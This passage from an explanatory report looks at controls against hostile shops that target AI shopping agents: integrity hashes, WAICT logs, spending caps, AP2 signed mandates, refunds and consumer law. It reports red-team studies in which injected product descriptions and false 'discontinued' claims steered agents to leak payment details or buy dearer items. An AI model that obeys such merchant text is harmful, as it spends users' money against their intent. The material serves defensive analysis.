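Browsers can already check some code against a fixed record. Under a standard called Subresource Integrity, a page includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, for each script it loads from elsewhere. If the script's hash doesn't match, the browser refuses to run it. Most browsers support this, and the web's main standards body published a draft of a newer version, W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), in March. The check protects an honest shop from a supplier who alters a fixed file. It would not have worked for polyfill.io, whose server generated the script separately for each request. It also doesn't stop a dishonest owner, who can update the hash.

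Rosenberg's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, written for Cloudflare, describes a broader proposal called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). A participating site publishes a manifest listing the hashes of the files a browser may load from it. A public log records each new manifest, and a separate host keeps the files for anyone to inspect. When a browser opens the site, it checks that the manifest is in the log and that the files match the hashes.

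The log for each site is a hash chain. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are successive manifests and H is the hash function, the log's running values are

> c₁ = H(m₁)
>
> c₂ = H(c₁, m₂)
>
> c₃ = H(c₂, m₃)

If a shop later replaced m₂ with something harmless, both c₂ and c₃ would change. Independent organisations called witnesses sign the state of the log as it grows, so they would refuse to sign a rewritten log.

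Such a log shows that a site's code changed, but not whether the change is hostile. Rosenberg states that the log neither helps detect malicious code nor prevents its distribution. A shop owner can log a hostile version like any other, and browsers will accept it. Afterwards, a victim can use the log to prove which code the shop sent, and an auditor can search the old versions.

It could also make cloaking riskier, since a shop that sends agents a special script would have to log that script too. This only helps if there are few enough versions for auditors to read. Rosenberg considers eight valid versions at a time manageable and suggests that the witnesses' signatures could expire after a week. In that case, the number of versions a site could serve at any moment would be roughly

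> updates per day × 7

A shop that updates its manifest daily could serve about seven versions, while one that updates it hourly could serve 168. The shop could reduce the number by logging only its scripts and fetching prices and descriptions separately, but then a hostile sentence in a description would never appear in the log.

Sites choose whether to join, and they can leave. Rosenberg describes a waiting period, for example 24 hours, to prevent sudden exits. During that time, browsers would reject unlogged versions of the site. An operator could still leave, wait out the period, and then attack.

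*WAIT* (2021) proposed that browsers check web applications against a public log. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* describes an early WAICT prototype that users can switch on in Firefox Nightly, a test version of the browser. The specifications are still in development, and the main examples are encrypted messaging apps. Those apps can send every user the same code, which is much harder for an online shop to do.

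### Spending caps and single-use cards

A spending cap limits how much money an attacker can take through a hostile page. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a pair of shoes but sets a limit of $100, which Visa's network then checks. Visa also describes payment tokens, substitutes for the card number, that only one agent can use. A developer needs Visa's approval to use the system for real purchases. These are the company's own descriptions, and they include no figures for how much fraud the controls prevent.

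With a $40 cap, the shop can overcharge by at most $8 for the $32 kettle. In the earlier example, an edit that earned $50 per success broke even at a success rate of 0.4%, so one that earns $8 would need a rate of 2.5%.

A single-use card number stops working after one payment. At Guardio's fake Walmart store, it would have kept a thief from using the number again, but it would not have prevented the first charge.

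### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user authorised. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on signatures and limits to contain the damage.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the process. After the agent fills the basket, the shop signs a record of the checkout. The agent then needs two signed authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the shop that the agent may buy this basket, and the Payment Mandate tells the payment companies that it may pay for it. Each contains the same fingerprint:

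> hash in the Checkout Mandate = hash in the Payment Mandate = H(the checkout signed by the shop)

If the user is present, they approve the final checkout on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. If they are away, they approve conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent signs the final mandates itself.

This design handles a case that comparing the order with the request could not. If the shop signs a checkout for $32 and then tries to charge $48, the charge no longer matches the Payment Mandate, and the payment companies should reject it. The agent also need only show each company the conditions that company has to check, so the payment companies could see the $40 limit without the shop seeing it.

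The payment companies check the conditions on the payment, but the shop checks the conditions on the basket, so a dishonest shop could ignore a condition that rules out warranties. Someone who repeats the check in a later dispute would discover this from the signed records.

The table shows how each control would affect the kettle shop. It follows from the way the controls work, not from an experiment.

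| What the shop does | $40 cap | Single-use card | AP2's signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs for $32 and charges $48 | Stops it | No effect | Stop it if the payment companies check |
| Charges the card again a month later | Depends on whether the cap covers the total | Stops it | Stop it if the payment companies check |
| Raises the price from $32 to $39 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
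| Adds a $6 warranty | No effect | No effect | Provide evidence if the user's conditions excluded it |
| Sends a used kettle as new | No effect | No effect | Provide evidence only if the checkout states the condition |

AP2 is a published specification with sample software, but evidence from real shops is lacking. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They conclude that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can manipulate the agent before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already objected that AP2's mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it.

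### Steering an agent within its limits

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this weakness by running AP2's sample agent with hostile text in a merchant's product descriptions. Instructions to look up another user's payment method worked in 90% of 50 trials, and attempts to corrupt the basket worked in 56% of 50. The success rates were 32% and 14% before the researchers reworded both attacks over three rounds.

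In the third attack, the merchant put false claims in the product description instead of instructions. For example, the description said that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. GPT-5.5 did so in 41.1% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%, so a model can learn to discount such claims.

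Google's consumer assistant rejected one of these claims in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. A page without the claim never changed the assistant's recommendation.

Louck and colleagues also checked which manipulated purchases from tests of 27 models AP2's limits would have stopped. They used a list of permitted payees and a cap on the amount. AP2's sample agent for absent users includes both limits, but the sample for users who are present leaves them empty.

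| Effect of the merchant's text | Cases | Result with AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different company | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| A higher price for the same product | 534 | A cap at the requested price stopped all of them |
| An unrequested item, with the same total | 597 | None stopped |
| A dearer product | 567 | A tight cap stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

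To cover more cases, the researchers built a defence that compares the signed basket with the listing the agent saw. It catches the unrequested item because it wasn't in the listing. But the defence accepted all 68 baskets from successful attacks of the third kind, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

For those baskets, Louck and colleagues added a rule that requires the user to confirm any product more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had given no budget, but none of the eight where the user had given one. They argue that stating a budget therefore removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic. If a user allows $40 and a false claim steers the agent from a $25 kettle to a $39 one, the purchase is within budget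 and the user isn't asked to confirm it.

### Whether approval by the user helps

A person probably still reviews most agent purchases. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* describes cardholder approval as a normal step, but predicts that some purchases will soon be fully autonomous. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), in *Fortune*, reports that many shoppers also remain wary of letting an agent make the final decision.

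Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this limit but ran no tests with users. The experiment by Cuvin and colleagues gives some indirect evidence, since people who did the shopping themselves fell for pre-ticked add-ons about half the time. Someone who delegated the order and is asked to approve it an hour later may look even less closely. But AP2's trusted screen could list each item plainly, while the shops in the experiment were built to mislead.

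Even a few careful users could deter a shop that wants to keep its customers. In the earlier example, an edit that earned $5 per victim became unprofitable once more than one victim in 4,000 exposed it. If 1% of users notice the wrong item on the approval screen and one in 20 of them reports the shop, there is one report for every 2,000 attempts, twice that threshold. An approval screen with a button for reporting the shop might therefore be a stronger deterrent than one that only lets the user cancel.

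### Refunds and proof of what the user asked for

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises future protection for eligible US cardholders when a registered agent's purchase deviates from the request the cardholder approved. The agent must have sent that request to American Express, and the cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. The company warns that claims might fail if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" product.

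A user who asked for one named kettle and received another would have a good claim. A user who asked for "a good kettle" might have none, and someone who paid $39 under a $40 limit wouldn't have one either. Even when the user gets a refund, it deters the shop only if the shop pays for it. If the card company covers the cost, the user is no worse off, but the hostile edit is as profitable as before.

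Existing US law treats debit and credit cards differently, according to Mondaq's legal alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a payment is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit card rules also arguably treat the agent's purchase as authorised, but they let the consumer dispute charges for goods that the consumer didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed. In practice, the merchant bears that loss. A user who receives a used kettle instead of a new one is therefore better off if they paid by credit card.

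According to the alert, the position between users and their banks is fairly clear, but there is no settled answer when a user blames the company that provides the agent. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that such disputes will depend on proof of what the user authorised, which the bank may lack. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed.

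Signed mandates would supply some of the missing evidence, but that evidence could help either the user or the shop. It would help the user if the shop charged more than it signed for. But if a false description led the agent to sign for a more expensive kettle, the mandate would show a valid order for that kettle, and the user would also need a copy of the description to show why the agent chose it.

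### Complaints and a shop's reputation

An agent's developer could keep its own record of complaints and stop sending orders to shops that receive too many. A complaint rate calculated over a shop's whole history would react too slowly to an edit made during site maintenance. Suppose a shop has had complaints about 2% of 50,000 past orders, and an edit raises the rate to 3% for the next 1,000. Its overall rate would rise only to about 2.02%.

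A developer that counted only the last 1,000 orders would see 30 complaints instead of the usual 20. But about 2% of honest shops would have at least 30 by chance, so a developer monitoring 10,000 honest shops would wrongly suspect about 200. That is too many to block automatically, but the counts would help the developer decide whose saved pages to examine first. Users also can't complain about a false claim that none of them discovers.

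### Laws against misleading a buyer

Lawmakers wrote consumer protection law with human buyers in mind. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. UK law has a similar test, and the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in general terms. A shop that invents a higher earlier price to make its current price look like a discount risks breaking these rules whether a person or an agent reads the page.

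Text that only agents receive is a harder case, because the shop could argue that no person saw the text and so no consumer was misled. The better argument seems to be that the agent was buying for a consumer, who ended up with an unwanted purchase. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision, which would support this second argument.

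The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), concerns agents that a business uses itself, for example to answer customers or process refunds. The CMA holds the business responsible if such an agent does something illegal, such as misleading a customer. The kettle shop's case is different because the shop misleads an agent that a customer is using.

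According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, including for misleading practices. A shop with a turnover of $10 million could be fined up to $1 million. If one discovered edit in 100 led to such a fine, the expected cost of discovery would rise by $10,000. Added to the $20,000 in the earlier example, this would raise the success rate needed to break even from 4% to 6%. A fine on the company would not directly affect a dishonest contractor, and it would do little to deter the owner of a throwaway site if nobody can identify them.

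How courts would divide responsibility is uncertain. Greenwood writes in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that there is no regulation specific to purchases by agents and no definitive ruling on who is responsible for mistaken ones. Companies have to work out how older laws apply. In the cases described earlier, the nearest example of official action is the US sanctions on Funnull, the buyer of polyfill.io, but the losses the Treasury reported did not come from the altered script.
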